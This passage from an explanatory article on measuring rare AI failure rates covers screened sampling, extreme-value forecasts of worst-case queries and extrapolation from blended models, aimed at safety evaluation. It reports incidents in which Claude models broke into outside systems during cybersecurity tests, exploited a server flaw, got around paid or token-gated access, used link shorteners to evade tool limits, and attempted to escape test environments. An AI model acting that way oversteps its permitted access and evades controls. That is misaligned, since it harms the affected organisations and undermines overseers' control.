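In a typical category, the failure rate varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions. The most recent conversations are therefore probably the best to replay.

### Screening traffic, then sampling both parts

OpenAI's stated floor of about one failure in 200,000 messages is due to the size of its samples. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating the rates of rarer failures by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. A company can do the same with real traffic by using a classifier that takes little compute to flag suspicious conversations, then having a more careful judge check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations.

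Suppose the classifier flags 1% of traffic. The judge checks 1,000 flagged conversations and finds 50 failures (5%), then checks 1,000 unflagged ones and finds none. The flagged conversations contribute 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, to prevalence, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.07%. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of unflagged conversations could be failures. These make up 99% of traffic, so they could contribute almost 0.3% to prevalence. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged conversations, and the classifier may be catching almost every failure or only about one in seven.

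Checking another 1,000 flagged conversations would barely change this. Another 1,000 clean results from the unflagged part would halve that part's upper bound, and about 6,000 clean results in total would lower it to 0.05%, equal to the flagged part's contribution.

Screening can even raise the upper bound on prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.05%, checking 2,000 conversations at random from all traffic would find one failure on average. One failure in 2,000 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.24%, lower than the screened design's bound of about 0.35%. The screened design found 50 times as many failures, but it used half its checks on 1% of the traffic.

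In September 2026, Anthropic reported a search of this kind. Its Claude models had broken into real systems outside the company during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents already known, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe.

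Random sampling could not confirm that the first scan missed nothing. Even if a random sample of 100,000 of the other 472 million transcripts contained no failures, the scan could still have missed about 14,000. Confidence in the scan therefore has to come from the kind of failure it looks for. A model that attacks a computer over the internet will usually leave an address in its transcript, so a search for addresses should catch most attacks, but dishonest answers and bad medical advice leave no such trace.

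The choice of logs to search matters as much as the classifier. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the company hadn't realised it should include.

The seven runs were also tightly clustered. They all came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had left internet access open, and four attacked the same target. The overall rate of seven in 481 million, or about 1.5 in 100 million, mostly reflects how many unrelated transcripts Anthropic searched. The rate among tests with the same mistake must have been far higher.

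### What a log review can and can't measure

Companies also publish failures they come across in their logs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups such cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

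The review presents these cases as examples, which can't be used on their own to calculate a failure rate. That would also require knowing how many comparable tasks Claude carried out and how likely the search was to catch a case. Since the cases come from tests and internal use, even a complete count would describe those settings and not what customers experience. The review does show that these four kinds of failure exist, and a developer can now write a judge for each kind and count those failures in a random sample.

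Another Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%). All the runs come from one cybersecurity evaluation, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The figure is therefore close to an estimate of q(x), the failure probability for a single input, and provides almost no information about prevalence across other uses.

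Safeguards also change what later logs contain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and ends the task. Completed escapes can then fall even if the model tries as often as before, so anyone comparing periods has to count blocked attempts too.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A forecast can also cover more queries than anyone has tested. Jones and colleagues start with a small test set and use q(x), the probability that query x produces a failure, as a severity score for each query. This score is higher for a query that fails once in a million runs than for one that fails once in a billion, although both would almost certainly pass a single test. The researchers then study how the highest scores grow as the set gets larger.

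First convert each probability to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises as q rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ eventually follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

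ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting back with q = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)) gives a forecast of the failure probability of the worst query among n.

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln q by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries fails once in a million runs and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000, −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases lower −ln q to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the worst of 10,000 queries should fail about once in 460 runs, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

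To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. In most experiments, a failure meant one particular harmful answer, whose probability they could calculate from the model's token probabilities. The table shows their average errors, converted to factors, and compares the method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores.

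| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 50× | 250× |
| Share of queries above a chosen q | 6× to 7× | 2,000× to 11,000× |
| Chance of at least one failure in n queries | 20× | 320× |

The extreme-value fit is much more accurate than the bell curve but still rough. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average in the table, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. The fit underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tends to overestimate, which is the more cautious error.

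The errors were far smaller, a factor of about 1.5, in an experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But these were easier cases, in which the worst queries failed often. The researchers estimated q from 100 to 500 answers per query, so they could only detect failures in queries that failed at least about once in 500 runs.

The forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

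The longest forecasts estimated the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 queries. The researchers drew these queries repeatedly from the same 100,000, so the tests could never contain a query worse than the worst of those 100,000. A deployment with billions of queries is thousands of times larger than the largest test. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source in every experiment, so the results don't show what happens when users change.

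Angell and colleagues use the same theory for a related forecast. If the n queries are independent, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above some level τ is

1 − P(q ≤ τ)ⁿ.

This is the direct-sampling formula, with the share of queries above τ in place of p. The main difficulty is estimating P(q ≤ τ) when no tested query came close to τ.

### A separate region that the sample missed

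These forecasts assume that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme members of the group the tester sampled. A separate failure region breaks this assumption. In the example above, suppose one query in 100,000 also belongs to a region, such as one topic in one language, where the model fails 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including any query from that region. If it includes none, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, are the same as if the region didn't exist.

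| For 100,000 queries | Forecast | With the region |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7% | 90%, if any query falls in the region (63% likely) |
| Chance of at least one failure | 12% | 64% |
| Prevalence | 1.3 in a million | 10.3 in a million |

Extreme-value theory still holds here, but it describes the far end of the distribution, and the ten highest of 1,000 scores don't extend far enough to include the part that matters. A straight line through those ten points is no evidence against a separate region of failures, because the line would be just as straight if one existed. Unless near misses surround the region, a larger test set won't bend the line until a query lands inside.

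### Extrapolating from blended models

Another kind of forecast varies the model instead of the number of queries. The tester blends the model with a less safe version of it by taking a weighted average of the logits the two give each possible next token. Blends weighted towards the less safe version fail often enough to measure with few runs. The tester measures the failure rate of several blends, plots its logarithm against the original model's share, and extends the line to a share of 100%.

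In the simplest case, where a single token decides whether an answer is harmful, each equal step in the blend multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, so the log-odds should follow a straight line. Suppose the less safe version fails half the time and the original once in a million. A blend with a quarter of the original would fail 3.1% of the time, and an even blend 0.1%. With 10,000 runs of each, the tester would see about 310 and 10 failures. Extending the line to the original triples the error from those ten failures, so the forecast would typically be within a factor of about 2.6 of the true rate. Running the original model 20,000 times would almost certainly produce no failures.

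For long answers, the straight line is only an observed pattern, and it may not hold for every model or prompt. On harmful requests to the small model Qwen 3 4B, the method can separate those that succeed at least once in 100,000 runs from those that never do. It does this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. Sorting requests by risk requires less accuracy than estimating their failure rates.

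Blending can also miss failures, much as a search misses those in a region it hasn't sampled. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer in 2 of 100,000 runs, and the less safe version gives it no more often. In the even blend, this kind makes up about 3% of the failures, too few to affect the line. The tester would still forecast one failure in a million, when the true rate is 21 in a million. The tester would need about 150,000 runs of the original model to have a 95% chance of finding the second kind.
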